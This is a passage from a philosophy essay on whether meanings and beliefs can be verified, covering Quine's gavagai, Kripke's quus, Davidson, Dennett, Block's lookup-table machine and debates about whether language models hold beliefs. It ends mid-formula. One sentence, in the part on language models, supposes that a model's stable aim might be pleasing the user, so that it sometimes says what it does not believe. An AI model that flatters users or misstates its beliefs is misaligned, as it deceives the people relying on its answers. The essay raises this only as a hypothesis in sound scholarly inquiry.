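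People stop grounding when they understand each other well enough for their present purpose. This is close to von Glasersfeld's observation that adjustment stops when nobody notices a discrepancy, but Clark counts the result as success. If Ann and Ben are deciding whether to send Carol flowers, they need to know who is ill and where she lives, and they both do. If they are drawing up Ben's family tree, their understanding of "aunt" isn't good enough, and the problem will probably show up in the tree.

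Ludwig Wittgenstein went further and questioned whether a private item could be the meaning of a shared word at all. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, the things might keep changing, or some boxes might be empty. Wittgenstein says that if people still use the word "beetle" successfully with one another, it can't be the name of the thing in the box. He was thinking mainly of words like "pain", which we are tempted to regard as names for something each of us knows only from our own case.

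Meyer (2008), in *Why Private Meanings Are Incoherent*, makes a similar argument against von Glasersfeld. Meyer asks what it could mean for two people's private meanings to be compatible. As von Glasersfeld himself stresses, compatibility can only be tested publicly, through what people say and do. The private meanings then seem to make no difference, like the beetles in Wittgenstein's example.

This argument counts only against a difference that could never affect what anyone says or does. The difference between Ann and Ben can affect what they say. If they are asked whether an uncle's wife is an aunt, Ann will say no and Ben will say yes. Ann's narrower concept explains her answer even before she gives it. Von Glasersfeld's mermaid with legs is similar, since someone who imagines a mermaid that way would draw her that way.

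If meaning lies in public use, we can observe much of what people must share to mean the same thing, and conversation is good evidence that they share it. But conversation mostly tests the uses that come up. Ann and Ben have agreed about every aunt they have discussed, but they would disagree the first time they discussed a woman Ann knew to be an uncle's wife.

### How many concepts of a finch?

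Such hidden differences can affect names for ordinary things as well as words like "justice", where they might be expected. *Avoiding Conflict* mentions the philosopher Diego Marconi, who gave "spoon" as an example of a word that speakers know in more or less the same way. But the linguist William Labov found that people put the boundary between cups and bowls in different places.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the variants. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and each question appeared twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random.

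The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the people who judged each word into groups with similar answers. The model is biased towards fewer groups, so it adds one only if that explains the answers sufficiently better. It also allows for individuals answering inconsistently. The researchers found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more variants exist in the whole population, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. For some words the estimate was about 50.

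Many of these variants are rare, so the chance that two people share one is more informative. The model's estimates of this chance ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals, depending on the word, and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a seal is graceful. They agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided about gracefulness. Grouping people by these answers gave 6 to 11 variants for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician, much as before.

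In the first experiment, people also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They tended to guess about two-thirds, whether most people actually agreed with them or hardly anyone did. Their guesses rose only for the answers that nearly everyone gave.

It is mainly people in the minority who greatly overestimate agreement. Suppose 70 people out of 100 choose the penguin and 30 choose the whale, and all of them guess that 67 will agree with them. The 70 are almost right, while the 30 guess 37 too many. Like Ann with "aunt", the 30 don't realise that they are in the minority.

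Marti and colleagues therefore give good evidence that people often differ, without knowing it, in how they think about the things that ordinary words name. It is less clear that they counted meanings. People who disagree about whether a finch is more like an eagle or a chicken might still pick out the same birds as finches, which the study didn't test. One person may be comparing size and the other diet. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of similarity depend on what people compare, but say that different judgements still indicate some underlying difference. That is true, but the difference may be in what people take "similar" to mean.

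Marti and colleagues measured concepts through people's answers because, they say, nobody has a complete account of how the mind represents concepts. Their groups are therefore models built from behaviour, like a teacher's model of a pupil. Two people in the same group gave similar answers to 36 comparisons but might have disagreed about the next one, which is partly why the researchers think their counts are probably too low. Still, by asking everyone the same carefully chosen questions, they found differences that the people themselves hadn't suspected. This counts against the claim that no one can know whether two people's concepts differ.

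Marti and colleagues had to use words to compare people's concepts. When two people disagree about whether a seal is graceful, they may have different concepts of a seal, or the same concept of a seal and different concepts of grace. Marti and colleagues mention this possibility themselves. They could ask people what they mean by "graceful", but they would then have to interpret the replies.

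## Is there always a fact about what a thinker means?

Von Glasersfeld never doubted that other people have concepts. On his view, Ann has a concept of an aunt, but Ben has no access to it. Two arguments from the later twentieth century lead to a more radical view, that beyond a certain point there is no fact about what Ann means. One is Quine's argument about translation, and the other is an argument about following rules that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein.

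### Radical translation

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned. She has no interpreter, dictionary or related language, so her only evidence is what happens around the speakers and how they behave. Quine calls this task radical translation.

A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". A linguist studying his language writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. She can't test this guess just by listening. If the language has words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit", someone who sees a white rabbit may say only one of them, and she won't learn that the other two also apply. So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and see whether the man agrees.

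That requires her to recognise a yes. Perhaps people always answer her questions with "evet" or "yok". She can repeat a man's remarks back to him, and if he usually replies "evet", the word probably means yes.

After many trials, she finds that people say yes to "Gavagai?" when she would say yes to "Rabbit?", and no when she would say no. Quine would say the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning, which consists of the sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree and those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. She has tried only some situations, so she may be wrong that the stimulus meanings match, but there is a fact about whether they do.

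### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

The difficulty begins when she asks what kind of thing the word "gavagai" applies to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of a rabbit's life. If the word applied to parts or stages instead, people would still say yes and no on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

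The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to show that gavagais are whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But first she has to decide which native expression means "is the same as", and she can translate that expression in more than one way too.

| Native expression | Rabbit manual | Part manual | Stage manual |
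|---|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part | rabbit stage |
| the expression in her question | is the same as | is part of the same rabbit as | is a stage of the same rabbit as |
| answer when she points twice at one rabbit | yes | yes | yes |
| answer when she points at two rabbits | no | no | no |

Quine thought that a translator could keep making such adjustments, for instance to plurals and pronouns, until each column became a complete manual for the language. All the manuals would fit everything the speakers say or are disposed to say.

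In practice the linguist will choose "rabbit". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes the working rule Quine attributed to her, that a short expression probably refers to a lasting object that moves as a whole against its background. Quine accepted the rule as a policy for translators but denied that it was a discovery about the speakers.

### Words and whole sentences

Quine's "Gavagai" example illustrates what he called the inscrutability of reference. All the translation manuals agree that someone who says "Gavagai" is saying that a rabbit is there, and they disagree only about what the word refers to. The example came to stand for his thesis that translation is indeterminate, but he remarks in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) that it never illustrated that thesis.

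The same effect is easy to produce in English. Quine suggests taking "Tabitha" to name the whole universe except the cat Tabitha. If we also take "is asleep" to be true of the universe minus an animal exactly when that animal is asleep, the two changes cancel out, and "Tabitha is asleep" is true in the same circumstances as before.

Quine's more controversial thesis, about whole sentences, is that two translation manuals could fit all behaviour and still translate the same sentence in ways that no adjustment within the sentence would reconcile. One translation might even be true and the other false. Differences in how the manuals translate other sentences would compensate for the disagreement. This would happen mostly with theoretical sentences, which are only loosely connected to anything the speakers can see.

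He had no example from a real language, since nobody is likely to carry out radical translation of the same language twice. But he described two theories of space, from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that suggest what an example might look like. In one, space is infinite and solid objects keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere, and everything, including rulers, shrinks as it moves away from the centre. No observation could distinguish the two theories. If the linguist's hosts had a theory of physics, one translator might interpret them as believing that space is infinite, and another as believing that it is finite.

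### Chomsky's objection

In 1968 the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine treated the study of language differently from every other science. Evidence always leaves room for rival theories, including theories of space, but few physicists would conclude from this that there is no fact about whether space is infinite. It is unclear why we should conclude that there is no fact about what someone means.

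Quine replied that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to this ordinary underdetermination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates his view with temperature. Given a theory of physics, the motion of a gas's molecules fixes its temperature. But Quine thought that even if we knew all the physical facts, we could still translate the hosts' sentences in conflicting ways, and he concluded that there was no further fact to find. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he says that dispositions to observable behaviour are all there is for a theory of meaning to be right or wrong about, so the indeterminacy is not due to human limitations.

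Chomsky's objection assumes that speakers have a mental organisation that linguists can describe correctly or incorrectly, as physicists describe atoms. Quine leaves this organisation out mainly because we all learned to speak by observing other people's behaviour and having them correct ours. That is true, but it limits only the evidence available to a learner, not the mental organisation the learner develops. For example, two children can study the same worked examples of subtraction and learn different procedures.

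Quine could reply that such inner differences have nothing to do with meaning. He compared speakers of a language to bushes trimmed to the same shape, though their branches differ inside. He also considered two bilinguals who speak both languages in the same way, but whose nerves embody different ways of pairing the sentences when they translate. By examining their nerves we could learn which translation manual each of them uses, but not which manual is correct. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a single correct translation for a whole community. It is less effective against someone who wants to know what one particular person means, since Quine allows that there is a fact about how each bilingual pairs the sentences.

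The philosopher Robert Kirk raised a related objection. Quine has to assume that a translation's correctness depends only on the hosts' observable agreement and disagreement to conclude that there is no fact about which theory they hold. According to Kirk, that assumption already implies the conclusion, so the rival theories of space add nothing to the argument.

### Evans on combining words

Gareth Evans argued against the rabbit-part manual in "Identity and Predication" (1975). He distinguished a translation manual, which only pairs sentences, from a theory of meaning, which should explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words.

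The linguist, who knows the local word for "white", sees a brown rabbit with one white ear and asks the man, "White gavagai?" If gavagais are rabbit parts, he should say yes, because the ear is a white rabbit part. He says no. A manual that translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can still fit this answer if "white" means "part of a white thing" and only whole animals count as things. But then he should also say no to "White ear?", because the ear is part of a brown animal, and he says yes. If ears also count as things, the manual wrongly predicts a yes to "White gavagai?"

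The translator can avoid this problem by translating the word for "white" as "part of a white rabbit" when it appears with "gavagai" and as "part of a white ear" when it appears with the word for "ear". The manual then works, but only because the translator has used the idea of a whole white rabbit to say what the word for "white" contributes. It would be simpler to suppose that "gavagai" applies to whole rabbits.

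Evans assumed that the simpler explanation of the speakers' ability is more likely to be true of them. Defenders of Quine, such as Christopher Hookway, reply that a translator can always adjust the translation again, and that an adjustment seeming odd to us doesn't show that the speakers mean something else. The reply is correct if a translation manual only has to fit what people say. But scientists routinely reject theories that need a new adjustment for every result, and Evans had good reason to apply the same standard to theories of meaning.

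### Did you mean plus or quus?

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke raised a problem that doesn't depend on foreign languages or on limiting the evidence to behaviour. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quus. Quus is defined as follows:

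- if x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y;
- otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Kripke thought this suggestion was crazy, but he wanted to know which fact about you makes it false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic grants you a perfect memory and lets you consult every fact about your past behaviour and your mind. If you still can't find a fact that makes it true that you meant plus, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one. The same would apply to what you mean now, and to every other word.

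Your past answers don't help, because all of them involved numbers below 57, where plus and quus agree.

You might say that you had learned a general instruction and weren't relying on past answers. To add two numbers, you make a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" you meant "quount", which is to count in the ordinary way unless one of the original heaps had 57 marbles or more, in which case you say "5". If you explained "count" with another instruction, the sceptic could reinterpret that too. A mental picture of the two heaps wouldn't help either, because it doesn't specify how it applies to larger heaps.

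### Dispositions

You were disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked, which rules out the original quus. But Kripke gave three reasons for thinking that such dispositions aren't enough to make it true that you meant plus.

You have only finitely many dispositions to answer addition problems. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and your dispositions will fit both functions.

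Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also go beyond what can happen. A glass is fragile enough to break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass wouldn't have to change to break there, but you would need an impossibly large brain to add the longest numbers. With such a brain you might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that you have the potential to be world champion.

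Boghossian's argument still applies even though people add column by column. You don't need a separate disposition for every sum, because there are only a hundred pairs of digits to learn. But you also have to keep repeating the steps, and the sceptic can say that your rule was to repeat them for a billion columns and then write 5.

Kripke's other two reasons concern mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who regularly answers 28 to 19 + 19 because she doesn't carry the 1. If her dispositions determine what she means by "+", then 28 is the right answer to the question as she understands it, and she hasn't made a mistake. More generally, what she means is supposed to determine what she *should* answer, and her dispositions only determine what she *will* answer. Some philosophers deny that meaning creates any obligations, but most accept that an account of meaning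 must allow for mistakes.

Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that people mean addition if they reliably give the sum under normal conditions, such as when they are sober and rested. Critics object that such a person might mean a quus-like function and be getting the answers wrong. Warren could reply that this is impossible, because meaning addition just is having this reliable disposition. That reply is consistent, but it assumes the link between disposition and meaning that the sceptic asked him to justify. It also doesn't show that Smith means addition, since she forgets to carry even under normal conditions.

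### Causal theories of content

Other philosophers look for the missing fact in the causes of a thought. On a simple causal theory, an internal state represents rabbits if rabbits cause it. This theory has trouble explaining how anyone could mistake a hare for a rabbit. If hares at dusk also cause the state, the theory implies that it represents rabbits-or-hares-at-dusk, so a person who sees a hare at dusk and thinks "rabbit" is right.

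Jerry Fodor tried to solve this by arguing that hares cause the state only because rabbits do. If rabbits stopped causing it, hares would stop too, but if hares stopped, rabbits would still cause it. Ruth Millikan appealed instead to the state's biological function. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because such states helped its ancestors survive when there was food in front of them, not pellets.

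Both theories assume that we can pick out the right causes or functions without already knowing what the state represents. This is difficult when the candidates always occur together. Whenever a rabbit causes something, undetached rabbit parts are present too. In the frogs' ancestral pond, the food was flies, and the flies were small dark moving things, so frogs would have eaten equally well whether they snapped at food, flies or small dark moving things. A causal theorist therefore needs another reason to choose rabbits over rabbit parts, such as how the state combines with other states, as in Evans's argument.

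### Are some meanings more natural than others?

David Lewis offered a reason that could apply to all these cases. He thought that only some properties mark real similarities between things. For example, all green things resemble one another, but things that are "grue", meaning green before a certain date and blue afterwards, do not. Lewis called properties like green more natural, and held that when two meanings fit a speaker's use of a word equally well, the speaker means the more natural one.

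In 1983 Lewis applied this to Kripke's problem. He argued that you meant plus, because adding large numbers continues what you were doing before, whereas quadding them does not, and nothing in your mind amounted to an intention to change at 57. He likewise preferred "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part".

Hilary Putnam had argued that we can't fix what our words refer to by adding more theory, because the added theory is more words that someone can reinterpret. Lewis's answer avoids this problem because naturalness is supposed to constrain our meanings whether or not anyone has a theory about it.

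Lewis's answer makes two large assumptions. The first is that the world itself makes some groupings more natural than others. This is fairly plausible for gold or electric charge, but Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. The second is that people mean the more natural candidate even if they have never considered the alternatives. Critics point out that we usually know what we mean without working out which candidate is most natural. That doesn't refute Lewis, since the facts that make it true that you mean plus needn't be your evidence for it, but he would still have to explain why you are so seldom wrong about what you mean.

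Lewis didn't expect naturalness to settle everything. In 1975 he accepted that a good grammar could treat "gavagai" as true of rabbits or of their time-slices. He was much less willing to accept rival interpretations that gave a speaker radically different beliefs and desires. He said that if two such interpretations satisfied all his constraints, it would show only that he had left a constraint out. This is reasonable if we are already confident that people have definite beliefs, but it can't persuade someone who doubts that.

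Boghossian has suggested that facts about the content of thoughts may be basic, so that no other kind of fact explains them. Kripke called this sort of answer desperate, because it leaves the state of meaning addition by "plus" completely mysterious. This view assumes that a finite mind can be in a state that determines the answers to infinitely many sums, which is what the sceptic finds incredible.

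### What would follow if the arguments succeed?

If Quine is right, we would have to give up many ordinary beliefs. The philosopher Scott Soames gives the example of his belief that his son Brian often referred with affection to his pet rabbit, Bigwig. On Quine's view, Soames can't accept this as true in the ordinary sense, and Brian couldn't have settled the matter by looking into his own mind. Several critics consider this reason enough to reject the view, because people surely know what they themselves mean.

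Quine said that within our own language we can take our words at face value, so that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, whatever they are. Kripke thought it would be intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything. He suggested on Wittgenstein's behalf that we may say a grocer means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough. This is useful to know when we buy five apples from him, even if no fact about him makes it true.

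Von Glasersfeld's claim that we can never show a match would also need revising. Where meaning is indeterminate, a model that translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" neither matches the speaker's concept nor fails to match it, because the speaker has no concept that is definitely of rabbits rather than rabbit parts. But this applies only to models that fit all the facts equally well. A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "owl" is wrong, and so is a teacher who thinks that Max borrows.

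Quine set the brain aside because he thought that only behaviour mattered to meaning, so anyone who rejects that premise can still hope that neuroscience will help show what a thinker means. Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, allows facts about the brain and argues that they have the same limitation as facts about behaviour.

A scanner might show that a certain state occurs in the man's brain whenever he sees a rabbit, but he also sees rabbit parts and rabbit stages each time. A scanner might also show every step by which your brain gets from 68 + 57 to 125. But your brain breaks down on very long numbers, and the scan won't show whether it has failed to add or has followed a rule that always differed from addition for those numbers. Further scans would only produce more facts that fit both descriptions. To choose between the descriptions, a scientist would need a principle that connects these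 facts with meanings, such as Lewis's or Fodor's, and no scan could show her which principle to use.

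## Is a reliable pattern of behaviour enough for having a belief or a concept?

Kripke's sceptic asks for a fact behind your answers that makes it true that you mean plus. Some philosophers think that, for beliefs at least, there needn't be any such fact behind the behaviour. If Ben talks and acts exactly like someone who believes that Carol is ill, then he believes it, and an observer who sees the whole pattern has missed nothing. If these philosophers are right, knowing the whole pattern of someone's behaviour is largely enough to know their mind.

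### Radical interpretation and charity

In the 1970s the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave Quine's linguist a larger task, which he called radical interpretation. She has to find out what people believe as well as what their words mean, and she can't do one before the other, because what people say depends on both. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "What a handsome yawl!" Both boats have two masts, but a yawl's smaller mast is further back. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches.

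Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter should assume that people are mostly consistent and, by her own standards, mostly right. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view but seems to misdescribe something, you should suspect that he uses words differently before you suspect a mistake. If Kurt tends to say "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, the interpreter should take him to mean that it is raining, not that it is snowing.

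A charitable interpreter can still find that someone is mistaken, because the interpreter has to make sense of everything that person says and does. The girl who wrote 25 for 52 − 37 was right if her minus sign means "find the difference in each column". But if she agrees that the sum tells her how many sweets are left when she takes 37 from a bag of 52, then 25 is wrong by her own standards.

Davidson thought that interpretation requires charity. To be wrong about a yawl, you have to know that it is a boat, that boats float, and much else. He concluded that a creature couldn't have mostly false beliefs, because it would then have no beliefs at all. For him, we verify an attribution by showing that it belongs to the interpretation that makes the best sense of the whole person. A fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what someone believes, so there are no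 further hidden facts about those beliefs to check her model against. Davidson accepted that several interpretations might do equally well, but he expected them to differ only as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do, so he accepted much less indeterminacy than Quine did.

Von Glasersfeld could object that this interpreter finds her own beliefs in other people because she puts them there. Davidson would reply that she has no alternative, since she couldn't recognise a mind that shared almost none of her beliefs. That may be true, but such a mind could still exist.

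### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For example, you could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move.

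To show how much the strategy achieves, Dennett imagined a Mrs Gardner, whose husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car containing two people and a bottle will arrive soon. A Martian who knew only physics could get the same result by calculating the movements of countless particles, but would not know how the eavesdropper did it so quickly. Dennett concluded that the Martian had missed something real.

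Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) counts a pattern as real if it lets us describe some data more briefly than by listing all of it. For example, if a string of a thousand digits alternates between 0 and 1 except in ten places, we can say "alternating" and list the ten exceptions. Beliefs similarly let us summarise what a person does, with some exceptions.

Two observers may find different patterns in the same data. VanLehn's pupil, whose subtraction errors changed within a single test, is a possible example. One teacher might say that the pupil follows one wrong rule and often slips, and another that the pupil switches between two rules and seldom slips. Their predictions might differ on particular problems but be equally useful overall. Dennett thought that in such cases no deeper fact makes one description the true account of what someone believes. He therefore accepted more indeterminacy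 than Davidson expected. On his view, we verify an attribution by finding that it predicts well and that no simpler description predicts as well.

The teachers may still disagree about something definite, because the pupil follows some series of steps. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which mostly don't. Two children can both believe that 52 − 37 is 15, and share a concept of subtraction in the shallow sense, while one borrows and the other counts up. So even if Dennett is right about belief, behaviour may not reveal which method a child uses.

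### Beliefs as dispositions

According to dispositionalists, to believe something is to be inclined to act, speak and react in certain ways. In an example from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is thin skates warily, warns other people and dwells on the possibility of an accident. Ryle denied that the belief was an inner cause of all this. He compared belief to the brittleness of glass, which he took to be its tendency to break easily, not a further thing that makes it break.

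Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected that what a belief inclines us to do depends on what else we believe and want. A skater who believes the ice is thin may still head straight for it if he wants to impress his friends. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, discusses Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, which allows for this. To believe something, on this definition, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. Stalnaker likewise defines desire in terms of belief.

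Different pairs of beliefs and desires can fit the same action. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or he may expect rain and enjoy getting wet. If he later runs for shelter, he probably doesn't enjoy getting wet, but an interpreter could still say that he does and that he ran for the exercise. Dispositionalists need something like the principle of charity to rule out such explanations.

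To verify a belief on this account, we have to find out what someone would do in many situations, including some that never arise. A spy may behave like a loyal citizen for years but would behave differently if he thought he was safe. Dispositions can also be mixed. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when a white student does. He thinks we can describe all her dispositions without finding a yes-or-no answer to whether she believes what she argues.

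### Block's lookup-table machine

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, by which he meant the ability to think or reason at all. He considered the theory that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it, and described a machine that can do this but, he thought, has no intelligence.

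People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers recording every one in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the recordings that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. It repeats this for the whole hour. For a longer test, the programmers would make longer recordings.

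Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so we can learn nothing about his own ability from these games.

If Block is right, two systems could have the same capacities for behaviour although only one of them thinks. He would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information by quite different methods. He claims only that some methods, such as looking up recorded replies, don't count as thinking.

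### Can interpretationists answer Block?

Nobody could build the machine, because there are too many possible conversations. Block estimates that the programmers would need about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test would use 100 of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Interpretationists, as philosophers call Davidson, Dennett and their followers, can say that anything able to hold such a conversation in our world must do it more cleverly. Block replies that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. This is a good answer to someone who offers a definition, but a machine that nobody could build gives us little reason to doubt that behaviour is good evidence of thought.

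*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Block thinks recordings could help the machine even to say whether it is raining outside. He argues that a system can have only finitely many distinguishable sensory inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them. A robot with such a list would look out of the window and say that it was raining.

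An interpretationist could instead require that beliefs and desires be the best explanation of the behaviour, which is how Goldstein and Levinstein describe the view. If beliefs only have to predict behaviour, Block's machine has all of Aunt Bertha's beliefs. But the recordings explain the machine's replies better than any beliefs of its own would, so on the stricter version it needn't have any. That is the right answer about the machine, but the interpreter has to know about the recordings to reach it, so behaviour alone is no longer enough.

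### Representationalism

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that having a belief depends on a system's inner workings. In their view, to believe that it is raining, a system must have an internal state that represents rain and plays the right part in causing its behaviour.

*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) explains Dretske's version with the example of a creature that reaches for fruit. One of the creature's brain states regularly occurs when fruit hangs overhead. Reaching at those moments brings food, so the creature learns to reach whenever the state occurs. The state has come to control reaching *because* it indicates fruit, so Dretske says it represents fruit. If the state had occurred whenever fruit was near but had not affected anything, it would represent nothing.

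A representationalist verifies a belief by finding the state, showing what it indicates and showing that the system uses it. Block's machine would probably fail this test, because its states are only places in recorded conversations, and it has no state for rain that it uses wherever rain matters. There should be a fairly definite answer to whether such a state exists, but there may not be one to exactly what it represents, since the creature's state indicates undetached fruit parts as well as fruit.

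Dennett doubted that every belief needs its own internal state. He recalled that the designer of one chess program had said of a rival program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the rival program's play, although nothing in that program stood for the idea. He also pointed out that most of us believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though we have never considered the matter. Representationalists can reply that we work this out from other beliefs when someone asks. That is plausible for the zebras, but they would have to say that the chess program had a habit and not a belief about its queen.

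### Do language models have beliefs?

These theories give different tests for language models. Goldstein and Levinstein ask both whether the models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations. In one example they cite, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could then read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that such states also meet other philosophical conditions for representation, such as affecting the model's output and having been selected by training for what they track.

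Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action inconclusive. An AI agent that writes software can make a plan, test its code and revise the plan when a test fails, so it is natural to say that it believes there is a fault in the code and wants to fix it. But its goals come from the user's instructions, and small changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's behaviour. They consider whether each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, or whether a model has one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. Anyone who explains a model's inconsistencies as lies needs independent evidence that it is lying, because otherwise no inconsistency could count against the claim that it has beliefs.

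*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments that language models have no minds. One is based on the models' failures. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and the boy's surgeon then says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models give this answer even when the story is changed so that the mother dies instead. But many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah, and we don't infer that they can't reason. A failure is evidence against an ability only if lacking the ability explains the failure better than haste, distraction or something similar does.

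The other argument is that a model is only predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem. A prediction can also have more than one correct explanation, just as a full account of someone's neurons wouldn't show that the person had no beliefs. They recommend attributing beliefs to models in an undemanding sense unless there is good reason not to. One such sense is "F-belief", named after Fodor, which requires an internal state with the right content and causal role but none of the feelings that may accompany human belief.

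These replies show that neither argument rules out beliefs, but they don't show that models have them. Grzankowski argued in his earlier paper that we can't simply give GPT-4 tests designed for children. When a child passes, evolutionary biology and studies of the brain give us reason to think that she passes in much the same way as adults do. We have no such reason with a language model, so he thinks that researchers have to look inside the model.

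### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to identify propositional attitudes in AI systems. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a system that represents one group of people as often being refused loans may believe that this happens or may be aiming at it.

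He aims to produce a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers treats this as a new form of radical interpretation. Davidson let his interpreter use only behaviour as evidence. In 1974 David Lewis gave an imaginary interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked her to work out what he believed, wanted and meant. Nobody could collect all those facts about a person. For a neural network, Chalmers would start from the weights, activations, inputs and outputs, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers can get most of these.

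Researchers would still need a theory that connects the facts about a system with its attitudes. Chalmers says that many existing theories appeal to what a state carries information about, to how the system uses it, or to both, but that none is complete. Without a complete theory, two logs of the same system's attitudes could differ. For Block's machine, a researcher who went by behaviour alone would record Aunt Bertha's opinions, while a representationalist might record almost nothing.

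To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers also allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. It can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. Researchers could start logging such attitudes sooner, but recording that a system has a belief in this sense would imply less than saying that a person has one.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

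*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) tested how far the behavioural approach works with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

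There were 500 cases of each kind, with sixteen prompts per case. One prompt asked for a probability, two asked for a likelihood in multiple-choice form, and the other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of these put the same choice in different ways. A model might be told to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least one in three, or to decide whether to screen given that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person. It might also be offered a bet that paid two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. Someone who maximises the expected score should say yes to all three when the probability is above one in three.

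Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number per case, *z*, could account for all sixteen answers. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For each decision, they assumed that

log-odds of answering yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

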